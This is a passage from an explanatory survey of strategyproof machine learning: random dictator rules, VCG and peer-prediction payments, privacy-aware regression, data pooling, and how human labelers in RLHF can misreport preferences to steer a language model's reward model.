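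The paper also presents a randomised strategyproof rule, the iterative random dictator, whose ratio does not increase with the number of sources. Sharing inputs brings the ratio down to 3 for every class. A company can give all its managers the same emails, but it can't make them care equally about every kind of message. If the head of Sales cares mainly about Sales emails, the 3 − 2/n guarantee no longer applies.

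### From labelled examples to future cases

As in regression, an unlucky sample can give a source a reason to lie about its labels, so no rule that learns from samples is exactly strategyproof. Meir and colleagues extend their guarantees to learning from samples under each of two assumptions about how sources behave.

Under the first assumption, a source lies only if it would gain at least ε. With enough examples, probably no source can gain that much, so every source labels honestly. The expected error of the random dictator rule is then at most (3 − 2/n) times the minimum, plus ε.

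The second assumption is that a source that has a dominant strategy, meaning a report that is best for it whatever the others do, always uses it. Under a random dictator rule, every source has one. The source finds the available classifier it prefers over all future cases and labels the sample to match, even where it believes those labels are false. The error bound is the same, but the number of examples needed no longer depends on the number of sources. The false labels help the learner because they reflect the source's interests in all cases, not just those in the sample.

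With two classifiers, the designer under the second assumption can ask every source to label a single email, and each will answer with the label that its preferred classifier gives. One example is then enough to guarantee the ratio of 3 or 2, whereas under the first assumption a single honest label does not guarantee either ratio.

The second assumption requires sources to know their own preferences over cases they haven't yet seen, which is difficult for a busy manager. Under the first, by the paper's formula, each source must label about 300,000 examples for a class with VC dimension 3, ten sources and ε = 0.1. The second assumption lowers this only to about 200,000. Those numbers are sufficient and probably far higher than necessary, but the result gives little assurance for a sample of 1,000 emails.

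### Advice from outside

In regression with constant models, an outside prediction could lower the ratio without giving sources a reason to lie. Balkanski and Zhu show that this fails for classification with three or more labelings. For any fixed prediction, a deterministic strategyproof rule with a finite ratio must still follow a dictator on the nine-email example. The prediction may determine who the dictator is, but if everyone else agrees with the prediction, it is correct and the rule still follows the dictator, so the error is n − 1 times the minimum.

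Lotteries do little better. A strategyproof lottery that improves on 3 − 2/n when the advice is correct must have a ratio that grows in proportion to n when the advice is wrong. A company with 100 managers would risk a very poor filter to improve on a ratio of about 3.

Advice does help in a choice between two labelings, where a strategyproof rule need not be a dictatorship. The designer can choose a γ of at most 1 and divide the advised side's total by γ before squaring the two totals. The ratio is then 1 + γ if the advice is right and at most 1 + 1/γ if it is wrong. With γ = 0.5 these are 1.5 and 3, whereas the best deterministic rule with a ratio of 1.5 when the advice is right can reach 9 when it is wrong.

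### Whether a lottery is acceptable

Picking one person at random to decide for everyone is hard to defend when the decision matters. Meir, Almagor and colleagues mention a system that classifies tumours as malignant or benign from doctors' labels. Under a random dictator rule, one doctor's opinion would shape every patient's diagnosis, and the hospital would discard the other doctors' labels. The guarantee also holds only on average over draws. In the example with Sales and Personnel emails, the company draws once and has a one-in-three chance of getting a filter that makes 497 errors instead of 103.

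The lower bounds are the best argument for choosing a dictator by lottery. For rich enough classes, a designer who insists on exact strategyproofness and can't pay sources has no consensus rule available. The deterministic alternative is a fixed dictator, whose error with n sources can be n − 1 times the minimum. A lottery reduces the expected error to less than 3 times the minimum and gives each source the same chance of deciding.

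But this is a reason to prefer the lottery only over other strategyproof rules. A designer can give up exact strategyproofness, or reduce the choice to two classifiers and use the deterministic rule with ratio 3. In the five-email example, the lottery averaged 7 errors, only slightly fewer than the 8 that lying led to under the ordinary method. The lottery's guarantee is also weak on contested questions. Meir and colleagues consider their ratios not very useful once the minimum error exceeds about 5–10%. If the best classifier disagrees with 20% of the labels, a ratio of 3 permits disagreement with 60%, which is worse than tossing a coin for each case. Sources disagree most on such questions, so they also have the most to gain from lying about them.

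The lottery seems reasonable for a spam filter that the company rebuilds every week with new emails and a new draw, since good and bad draws average out and no single one does much harm. But a hospital that trains a diagnostic system once and uses it for years gets only one draw, so a good average over all possible draws does little to protect it from a bad one.

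## Paying sources or comparing their reports

The rules described so far give up some accuracy so that sources don't lose by reporting honestly. If payments are possible, a designer can keep empirical risk minimisation and its full accuracy, and charge each source for the harm its report does to the others.

### Charging for harm to others

Economists call this method the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, after its three inventors. In the version that Dekel and colleagues apply to learning, the designer returns the model with the smallest total loss on all the reports. Source i then pays

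pᵢ = (total loss of the model on the other sources' reports) − hᵢ,

where hᵢ may depend on the others' reports but not on source i's.

A source's full cost is its own loss plus this payment. Apart from hᵢ, which the source can't change, this cost is the model's total loss on the source's true labels and the others' reports. If the source reports honestly, the designer minimises exactly this sum, so no lie can reduce it further, whatever the others report.

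In the earlier example, two sources have true values 2 and 0. With squared loss and hᵢ = 0, if source A reports honestly, it has a loss of 1 and pays 1 for B's loss, so its total cost is 2. If A reports 4, its own loss falls to 0 but its payment rises to 4, so its total cost is 4. Against 99 sources at 0, A would have to report 200 to bring its loss to 0, and it would pay 396.

VCG payments make learning strategyproof for any loss function and any class of models, including lines with both a slope and an intercept, where project-and-fit failed. In the four-point example of that failure, source B's lie cut its own total error by 0.25 but raised A's by 1. With VCG payments, lying would raise B's error plus its payment from 1.25 to 2. As with other rules, learning from a sample weakens the guarantee to ε-strategyproofness.

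These advantages depend on several conditions. The first is that sources accept the payments. With hᵢ = 0, A has to pay to supply data, which no hourly rater would do. The designer can cover this payment with a fixed fee without changing A's incentives, because the fee doesn't depend on the report. But the fee must be large enough for sources whose honest reports impose large losses on the others. Dekel and colleagues consider payments to and from internet users impractical in many settings.

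The designer also has to know how much errors cost each source. Suppose A values each unit of its own loss at $10, but the designer charges A only $1 per unit of B's loss. A's best report is then about 3.64, which moves the model to 1.82. The designer could ask sources for these values and weight their losses accordingly. That would restore honesty, but it would give the most influence to whoever has the most money at stake.

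A third condition is that the designer finds the best solution exactly. Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014) note in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* that VCG is known to fail when the designer can only approximate it. If training stops at a model that isn't the best, a source may gain from a false report that happens to steer training to a better one. Neural network training isn't guaranteed to find the best model.

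Finally, the sources must not collude. Suppose two sources have the true value 2 and a third has 0, and let hᵢ be the smallest loss the others could have had without source i. If everyone is honest, the model is 4/3, and each source at 2 has a combined loss and payment of 0.67, of which 0.22 is the payment. If both report 3, the model is 2, and each pays 0.5 but has no loss, so both are better off. This works because each one's lie makes the other's exaggeration look less harmful. The third source's loss rises from 1.78 to 4.

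VCG-style payments also appear in research on language-model feedback, which the next section covers.

### Paying for effort

Many paid sources care about the work, their privacy or the fee rather than what the model predicts. The rules for such sources usually compare each report with the others. Most of these rules are weaker than strategyproof ones because they guarantee only that honesty is a source's best choice if the others are honest. Everyone being honest is then a Nash equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria in which everyone lies.

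Cai and colleagues study a buyer who gives each worker an input and asks for its label. Effort makes the label more accurate. If worker i spends effort e, its label is right on average and has variance σᵢ(e)². The buyer knows this relationship but can't observe the effort or the true label. It pays

cᵢ − dᵢ · (yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(xᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is the worker's label and f₋ᵢ is the model fitted to everyone else's labels.

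On average, the squared gap equals the variance of the worker's own label plus the variance of the others' prediction. The worker controls only the first part, so the worker's optimal effort doesn't depend on what the others do. The buyer chooses dᵢ to make the desired effort optimal for the worker, and cᵢ to make the expected payment just enough to compensate for that effort.

Suppose five workers estimate a constant, and effort worth e dollars gives a label with variance 1/e. The buyer wants $4 of effort from each. A worker minimises d/e + e, which is smallest at e = √d, so the buyer sets d = 16. The worker's label then has variance 1/4 and the average of the other four has variance 1/16, so the expected deduction is 16 × 5/16 = $5. With c = 9, the expected payment is $4. Actual payments vary, and if the errors are normally distributed, about 18% of workers will owe the buyer money.

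The buyer does as well under this rule as if it could dictate everyone's effort and pay only its cost. The result covers linear and polynomial regression, among other methods, and unlike VCG, the rule tolerates approximate optimisation. Knowing every worker's effort curve is a strong requirement, though.

The guarantee also covers only effort, because the model assumes that workers report whatever they find. If they could report anything, all five could skip the work, report 7 and collect $9 each.

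### Paying people who value privacy

Survey respondents may lie to protect themselves. Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett (2015), in *Truthful Linear Regression*, study a setting where the analyst can verify people's features, for example from a medical record, but nobody can check their answers. They assume the answers follow a linear model plus random noise.

Without privacy concerns, the analyst can pay each person

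a − b(p − 2pq + q²).

Here p is the prediction for that person from everyone else's data, and q is the prediction Bayes' rule gives from the person's own report. Apart from terms that don't involve q, the payment is −b(q − p)², so it is highest on average when q equals the person's expected value of p.

Using q instead of the raw report removes an incentive to misreport. Suppose answers average 0 overall, but someone whose own answer is 3 should expect similar people to average 1.5. If the analyst rewarded raw reports for being close to the others' average, this person would do best to report 1.5. Under the rule that uses q, an honest report of 3 gives q = 1.5 and so earns the most, if the others are honest.

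Cummings and colleagues add differential privacy, which lets one person's data change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. (This ε is unrelated to the one in ε-strategyproofness.) Each person's privacy cost is at most a personal constant times ε².

A single report can change a least-squares fit by any amount, so the analyst uses ridge regression instead and adds random noise to the coefficients. The ridge penalty biases the predictions, which makes honesty only approximately optimal. The analyst also splits people into two groups at random and compares each person's report with the prediction of the other group's model.

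As the number of people grows, honesty becomes approximately optimal for nearly all of them, and the model's error shrinks to zero. The total amount the analyst pays also shrinks to zero, because the privacy compensation required per person falls faster than the number of people rises. The paper notes that the total would not shrink if everyone wanted a fixed sum for taking part. Paying 10,000 people $1 each, for example, would cost $10,000.

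These results apply to very large populations. Suppose the model has one coefficient between −1 and 1, and answers deviate from it by at most 1. With 10,000 people, the paper's formulas keep the guaranteed ε below 0.02 but add noise that averages more than 0.6, enough to obscure most estimates. *Truthful Generalized Linear Models* (2022), which extends the method to logistic and Poisson regression, describes values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5 as sufficient in practice. An analyst with a normal budget would probably do better to offer less privacy and pay people more for the loss.

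### Buying datasets without a test set

A company that buys whole datasets has a similar problem. A fixed price pays sellers the same whether their data is true or false. The buyer could instead pay according to how well a model trained on the data performs on a test set, but often there is no test set, and when there is one, sellers may tilt their data towards it.

Peer prediction rewards each source based on its own report and those of its peers, so the buyer doesn't need to know the correct answers. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains the idea with hospitals that label medical images. The buyer pays each hospital for the mutual information between its labels and a peer's, which measures how much one set of labels reveals about the other. A hospital cannot increase this mutual information by altering its honest labels.

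Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extend this to datasets. They assume that all the datasets depend on an unknown parameter θ and are otherwise independent. The buyer scores dataset Dᵢ against the other sellers' combined data D₋ᵢ by the logarithm of

Σ p(θ | Dᵢ) · p(θ | D₋ᵢ) / p(θ), summed over all values of θ.

This sum is the probability of the others' data given Dᵢ, divided by the probability of the others' data without Dᵢ. A seller therefore scores well if its data makes the others' data easier to predict. The buyer then rescales the scores so that no payment is negative and the total stays within budget.

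Suppose a treatment's success rate is either high or low, with equal probability, and the maximum payment per hospital is $100. One hospital's true records make a high rate 80% likely. The other hospitals' records will point to the correct rate with 90% reliability. If they favour a high rate, the sum is 1.48, and otherwise it is 0.52. The hospital can expect these outcomes with probabilities of 74% and 26%. Its expected payment depends on what it submits:

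| Submission | Probability of a high rate, given the submission | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| True records | 80% | $79 |
| Every record twice | 94% | $77 |
| Invented records that favour neither rate | 50% | $73 |

The hospital earns the most by reporting honestly, but only about $2 more than it would by duplicating its records. If duplication benefits it by more than that in some other way, the payment won't stop it. A seller with no records at all also gets $73. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that someone without real data can profit from this kind of rule, especially by opening several accounts. They assume that the buyer can verify identities, but a verified seller can still invent data.

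The hospitals can also earn more by lying together. If all of them always submit records that make a high rate 90% likely, each gets about $96, and a hospital that switched to honest reports would get less. The score matches mutual information only when reports are honest, so the rule doesn't penalise this collusion.

The theorem guarantees only that honesty is never worse than lying if the other sellers are honest, which is also true of a fixed fee. The paper therefore gives conditions under which a seller strictly loses by submitting data that lead to a different conclusion about θ. If θ has a finite number n of possible values and each produces a different distribution of data, it is enough for the other sellers to supply n − 1 data points in total.

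For the mean of a normal distribution, the paper says the rule may miss some manipulations other than duplicating or withholding data. This seems too pessimistic, because a seller who adds 5 to every value makes the others' honest data look less likely, which lowers the seller's expected score.

### Better data for better contributors

Organisations that pool data may not want to pay each other, but access to the pool can serve as the reward. *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies organisations that all want to estimate the same average and have to pay for each measurement.

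Suppose there are 25 laboratories, and each measurement costs 1 and has a standard deviation of 100. A laboratory's total cost is its expected squared error plus its spending.

| Arrangement | Measurements per laboratory | Cost per laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 100 | 200 |
| All share, and each collects the ideal amount | 20 | 40 |
| All share, at equilibrium | 4 on average | 104 on average |
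| Cross-checking rule | 20 | about 74 |

Simple sharing encourages free-riding. If the other 24 laboratories collect 20 measurements each, a laboratory that collects none has a cost of only 21. The pool could require 20 measurements from every member, but a laboratory could make them up. It could even generate plausible extra ones from a few real measurements, which would pass a simple quality check.

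The cross-checking rule makes fabrication costly. For each laboratory, it does the following:

1. It draws 20 of the other laboratories' measurements at random and hands them over unchanged.
2. It compares their average with the average of the laboratory's own submission.
3. It adds random noise to the other 460 measurements before handing them over. The variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the difference between the two averages.

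The laboratory also learns how much noise the rule added, so it can give the noisy data less weight. In this example, honest averages typically differ by about 32, which makes the 460 noisy measurements about as informative as 120 clean ones. If a fabricated submission is off by 100, they are only about as informative as 16 clean ones.

It is an equilibrium for every laboratory to collect 20 measurements and submit them unchanged. The total cost is never more than twice the minimum, and in this example it is about 1.85 times the minimum. The extra cost arises because honest laboratories' averages also differ by chance, so they receive noisy data too. If the law prevents fabrication, requiring 20 measurements is enough to achieve the minimum.

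The rule has other equilibria. In one, all the laboratories add the same constant to their data and subtract it from their final estimates. They lose nothing, but an outsider who uses the pooled data gets the wrong answer. The rule also assumes that everyone is measuring the same average. A hospital with unusually old patients could submit accurate data and still receive noisier data in return, because the rule can't distinguish a real difference from a false report.

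### Dividing the reward fairly

Comparing reports can encourage honesty and still divide the rewards unfairly. With only two sellers, the rule of Chen, Shen and Zheng always gives both the same score, even if one supplies far more data. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, combine honesty with fairness by using a validation set T that the sources can't see. They value a group's combined data D at

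v(D) = log p(T | D) − log p(T),

which measures how much better the data predict T than the model could without them.

Each source's reward is its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to v when it joins, taken over all possible orders in which the sources could join one at a time. Sources that contribute equally to every group get equal rewards, and a source that adds nothing to any group gets no reward.

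In one test on synthetic data, two sources with 400 and 300 data points received 0.098 and 0.066. In another, the first source again had 400 points, the second had 300 new ones and the third had 250 copied from the first. The third source's data were worth slightly more than the second's when judged alone (0.135 against 0.131), but their Shapley value was lower (0.042 against 0.049) because copied data add less once the first source has joined.

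Using the Shapley value to make rewards fair weakens the honesty guarantee. If a source's reward were the value of its own data, honesty would be its best choice whatever the others submitted. The Shapley value also depends on the others' data, so honesty is best only if the source believes that their data fit the agreed model. Sim and colleagues argue that sources will prefer the honest equilibrium because it has the highest expected total reward, but a higher total doesn't guarantee that every source gets more.

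Their main experiments used three sources and four datasets: the synthetic data, heart disease records, power plant readings and images of blood cells. One source tried five kinds of misreporting:

- submitting only half its data;
- adding errors to its labels;
- submitting three copies of everything;
- adding mislabelled artificial examples;
- adding noise to its inputs.

Honesty gave that source the highest average reward on every dataset. It usually remained best when another source mislabelled some of its data. But when the validation labels were noisy enough, submitting half the data or adding label errors sometimes scored higher. The experiments tested only these five strategies, and a source that searched for the most profitable lie might find a better strategy.

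If no validation set is available, the designer can hold back part of each source's data and use it to judge the other sources' data. In the tests, honest reporting still earned the highest reward. However, a source could reduce the others' rewards by submitting mislabelled artificial data, which would benefit a competitor. Limiting the budget caused another problem, because with rewards capped at 0.06, a source that submitted three copies of its data earned the maximum, just as an honest source did.

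### Checking reports directly

Sometimes the designer can pay to find out the truth. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies audits of applicants, such as people seeking a loan. Cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by what the applicant loses if caught, is at least as large as the gain from cheating.

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, an applicant can get accepted by earning a credential, at a loss of 0.6, or by faking a statement of assets, at a loss of 0.2. Getting caught means a loss of 2 compared with acceptance. If audits catch 5% of fakes, the expected loss from faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. If they catch 40%, the expected loss is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. A detection rate of 20% would be enough. Because audits sometimes accuse honest people, they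 find that welfare is highest at the detection rate that just deters cheating.

Their model concerns people whom a finished classifier judges, but the same condition applies to training data. The company described earlier could gain up to $1,000 from one false report among 10,000. If the designer checked 1% of reports and caught every lie among them, the company would be deterred only if a caught lie made it lose at least $100,000. Such checks are possible only where later outcomes can confirm a report, which rules out matters of opinion such as search ratings.

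## Human feedback used to train language models

Much of the feedback used to train language models is opinion too, so developers can't check it against later outcomes either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The labelers are the sources here, and their choices are the reports.

The developer first fits a reward model, which gives every response a score r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is that a labeler prefers response a to response b with probability e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The developer picks the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language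 model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The result is a policy, which specifies how likely each response is for each prompt.

### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

Developers usually pool all the comparisons and train the reward model without data on who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data covering every pair of responses equally, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of winning a comparison. Voters can often manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favorite below its true place, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labelers have the same incentive.

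Suppose five labelers rank four responses. Three rank them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D.

| Response | Comparisons won, honest labels | Comparisons won, one false labeler |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 73% |
| B | 80% | 80% |
| C | 33% | 40% |
| D | 0% | 7% |

A gets the highest score if everyone is honest, but B wins if one of B's supporters falsely marks A as worse than both C and D. This labeler lies in only two of six comparisons, and neither involves B.

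Comparisons also show which response people prefer but not how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. Suppose including the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit each and the other 20% better off by ten. The average user would gain 1.2 units, but the information wins only 20% of comparisons. When there are several possible responses, false comparisons like those against A can give such a minority more influence than honest ones would.

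### Labelers who care about the policy

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study strategic misreporting as a game between k labelers. The designer describes each response by a list of d numerical features, φ. Labeler i has a private list of weights, θᵢ, and gets a reward of θᵢ·φ, the weighted sum of the features, from a response. The designer gives each labeler n fixed pairs of responses to compare. A labeler can choose any false weights and answer as someone with those weights would. Each labeler wants the final policy to have a high expected reward under their true weights, while the designer wants the highest average reward across labelers, known as welfare.

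Let Jᵢ be labeler i's expected reward from a policy, Dᵢ* its honest labels, D̃ᵢ its labels under some false weights, and D₋ᵢ the other labelers' data. An RLHF method π is strategyproof if, for all false weights and whatever the others report,

E[Jᵢ(π(Dᵢ*, D₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[Jᵢ(π(D̃ᵢ, D₋ᵢ))].

The expectations average over the labeler's random choices, because even an honest labeler sometimes picks the response it likes less. The definition therefore compares ways of answering, not individual labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose it to separate strategic lying from correcting random slips after the fact. However, it also counts as misreporting some behavior that few people would call lying. For example, a labeler that always picks a response it prefers by one point, instead of picking it 73% of the time, is misreporting under this definition because its labels fit larger weights.

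Their simplest example has two labelers and two features, say clarity and humour. Labeler 1 cares only about clarity, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about humour, with weights (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0).

| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true reward | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2's true reward | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total, honest reports | 1.00 | 0.75 |
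| Labeler 1's reward according to the false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total, after the lie | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises total reward picks *a* when both labelers are honest. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike humour, the method picks *b*, which raises labeler 1's reward from 1/2 to 3/4 and lowers labeler 2's from 1/2 to 0. The same lie can also manipulate a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler. If labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) and both labelers are honest, that method picks *a*, which gives each of them 1/2. After the lie, *a* appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1, so the method picks *b*.

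A single strategic labeler can do far more damage than this. In one version of the paper's construction, ten labelers each put weight 1 on the first of three features, an eleventh puts weight 1 on the second, and nobody cares about the third. Response a has the features (0.9999, 0, 0), and response b has (0, 0.01, 0.99995). True total welfare is about 10 for a and 0.01 for b. But if the eleventh labeler reports a weight of 10 on the third feature and nothing else, b appears to win by 9.9995 to 9.999. The labeler gains 0.01, and total welfare falls by a factor of about 1,000. Shrinking b's second feature makes the relative loss as large as desired.

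This attack works only because the liar can report a weight ten times as large as anyone else's. If the designer rescaled all labelers' weights to the same length, the false report would add only about 1 to b's total and the attack would fail. But rescaling doesn't stop every lie. In the two-labeler example, the false weights become (0.71, −0.71), and b still wins by 0.53 to 0.50.

### Why exact honesty can cost almost everything

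Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, welfare under any strategyproof method can fall to 1/k of the best possible level, where k is the number of labelers (1% for 100 labelers). This holds even with unlimited data.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so labelers can rank the responses in any order. Every labeler gives weight 1 to their favourite, slightly less than 1 to their second choice, and almost nothing to the rest. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof method must either be a dictatorship or choose between only two responses. A method limited to two responses does very badly when all labelers value only other responses. A dictatorship does badly when the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice and the dictator's second choice is everyone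 else's favourite. It then produces a total reward of about 1, when the dictator's second choice would have produced almost k.

Lotteries don't improve the bound. Suppose each labeler has a different favourite that is worthless to the others, but all of them share a second choice that they value almost as much. The shared second choice would give a total reward of nearly k, but a random dictator never picks it and gets a total of about 1. The random dictator's guarantee in classification relied on the triangle inequality, which doesn't carry over to rewards because two responses can be almost equally good for one labeler and completely different in value for another.

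If no reward is negative and the designer knows each labeler's weights, a random dictator rule, which draws one of the k labelers at random and uses the policy that labeler likes best, guarantees an average total reward of at least 1/k of the maximum. No method can guarantee more. The bound holds because the labeler drawn gets at least as much as it would under the policy that maximizes the total, and each labeler is drawn with probability 1/k.

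### The pessimistic median

To get a better guarantee, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict which combinations of features are possible and accept approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons alone.
2. Form a confidence set around each estimate, large enough that it probably contains the weights the labeler used.
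3. Consider every way of picking one list of weights from each confidence set, and take the median of each feature's weight across labelers.
4. Judge each policy by its lowest reward under any of these medians, and return the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

The last step, the pessimistic one, steers the method away from policies that look good only because the comparisons provide little information about them.

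The restriction is that the average feature values that policies can achieve must fill a box, meaning that the designer can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. If the designer also knows the reported weights exactly, the best policy under the median weights sets each feature to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. A labeler with a positive weight on some feature either already gets the maximum or faces a negative median that they can't make positive by lying. Lying can therefore only make things worse for that labeler, for the same reason as with the median of single numbers.

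With limited data, two bounds apply, each with probability at least 1 − δ. A labeler's gain from misreporting is at most

C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

and if everyone reports honestly, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

C · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

C stands for constants that don't depend on k or n. κᵢ is large when labeler i's comparisons provide little information about some policy the method might return. It covers every policy because a lie could make the method return any of them. κ* measures the same thing for only the best policy, using the labeler whose comparisons provide the least information about it.

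Labelers can still gain a little by exaggerating their preferences, because estimates are noisy. A small sample may make a labeler who slightly likes a feature appear to dislike it, and exaggerating protects against this. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such exaggeration doesn't weaken their bound on lost welfare.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving both terms of the accuracy bound takes four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many comparisons in total.

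The term that shrinks with the number of labelers also relies on a mistake, because the proof treats the median weight as an estimate of the mean weight. This is reasonable for a symmetric population but not for a skewed one. Suppose the policy can set a feature anywhere from −1 to 1, 60% of labelers have a weight of 0.1 on it, and 40% have a weight of −1. The median is 0.1, so the algorithm sets the feature to 1 and the average reward is −0.34. Setting it to −1 would have given +0.34. Adding more labelers makes the wrong choice more likely. The Pell Grant example has the same pattern, with a mildly inconvenienced majority and a minority with much at stake. The claim that the algorithm approaches the best policy therefore needs a further assumption, such as the mean and the median having the same sign for every feature.

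### Whether real responses fill a box

The box assumption is unlikely to hold for a language model. A response can't be very short and also cover every exception, so the designer can't set brevity and completeness independently. The assumption is more plausible for a few separate style settings, such as formality and choice of units.

Without the box, the median can reward lying even if the designer knows the reported weights exactly. Suppose the only possible responses are again a, with features (1/2, 1/2), and b, with features (3/4, 0). Three labelers have the weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9). The median weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so a scores 0.50, b scores 0.45, and the method picks a. The first labeler prefers b, which scores 0.75 under that labeler's own weights, while a scores 0.70. If the first labeler reports 0 instead of 0.4 for the second feature, that feature's median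 drops to 0.1. The score of a then falls to 0.35, below b's 0.45, and the method picks b.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) work out the true shape for a model that answers questions by choosing between two given responses. Each question contributes a line segment in the direction of the difference between the two responses' features. Adding up the segments gives a shape called a zonotope. For example, two questions with differences of (1, 0) and (1, 1) produce a slanted parallelogram. The shape is a box only if the two responses to each question differ in only one feature.

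### Voting on questions instead of features

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box assumption by combining labelers' views on each question instead of on each feature. Each labeler's vote goes to whichever of the two responses their weights favor. The designer can use any voting rule under which a vote for a response never makes that response less likely to be chosen. Labelers can't gain by lying, because a false vote can only help the response they like less.

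One such rule has the model give each response in proportion to how many labelers prefer it. This is a random dictatorship that draws a new labeler for each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the designer doesn't have to run this lottery, because a single model with randomised answers can give every labeler the same average reward as the lottery would, or come as close to it as desired.

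They also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if labelers never make mistakes, training and deployment involve the same mix of questions, and the model chooses responses with the probabilities that the fitted scores imply. This is consistent with the Borda result because the two results assume different uses of the scores. In the earlier example, B's supporter benefited from marking A as worse than C because the model always gave the highest-scoring response. If the model instead chooses between two given responses, the same lie makes it choose C over A more often, which B's supporter dislikes. Real fine-tuning probably falls between these two cases, since it favours high-scoring responses but penalises large changes to the model. If so, labelers have more reason to lie when the developer optimises harder against the reward model.

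If labelers sometimes choose the response they like less by mistake, a labeler can gain by exaggerating even under these conditions. A labeler that would honestly choose its preferred response 73% of the time can choose it every time, and the model will then give that response more often.

Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel, so it can lose nearly all the achievable welfare when a few labelers care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on datasets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and it lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. However, some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data ended up worse off than if the model had answered at random. This also happened to some annotators under pooled RLHF and the welfare-maximising policy.

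### Payments for a shared model

Payments may be more practical when the sources are customers instead of hired labelers. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider a company that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and its own reward model. The company maximises the groups' total value minus a penalty for changing the original model.

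Without payments, a group can gain by understating the value of its least favourite response, provided that it gives every response some value but not the same value. Suppose the original model gives responses x and y with equal probability. Group 1 values them at 1 and 0.5, and group 2 at 0.2 and 1. With one member in each group and a standard penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with weight 1), the outcomes are:

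| Group 1's report | Probability of x | Group 1's value | Its payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 1 and 0.5 | 43% | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| False: 1 and 0 | 55% | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The payment is a VCG charge for harm to the other group, adjusted for the change in the training penalty. The lie raises group 1's value by 0.06 but its payment by 0.09.

To calculate these charges exactly, the company has to train an additional model for each group that leaves that group out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can use models saved during the main training run, which takes almost no extra computation but weakens the honesty guarantee. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the company owing money to a group. If errors in processing the reported rewards never exceed ε, a group with w members can gain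 at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences.

One test of the charges used Llama-2 7B, an open language model, and two simulated groups, one that wanted harmless responses and one that wanted humorous ones. A group that exaggerated its size or preferences got a model it valued more, but the higher charge outweighed the benefit. A second test, on summaries, had the same result.

### Weights based on past accuracy

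In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) reward labelers with influence instead of money. In each round, labelers state the probability that one response is better than another. Once the customers' preferred response is known, the system multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 − α × (the labeler's average squared error), where α is a small number.

Honesty maximises a labeler's expected weight. If a labeler believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the labeler exaggerates to 1, the expected error is 0.30. Over T rounds, the system's total extra error compared with the best single labeler grows only in proportion to √T, so the average per round approaches zero. If the system instead weights all labelers equally or takes the median, that average can stay above zero however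 many rounds there are. Hao and Duan find that labelers in their setting benefit from lying when the system uses the median, because each labeler wants the system to select their own report, whatever the result.

That assumption about motives is the main weakness. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that labelers care about what the final policy does. A labeler with a cause could answer honestly for months so that their answers get more weight, then lie about the one question that matters to them.

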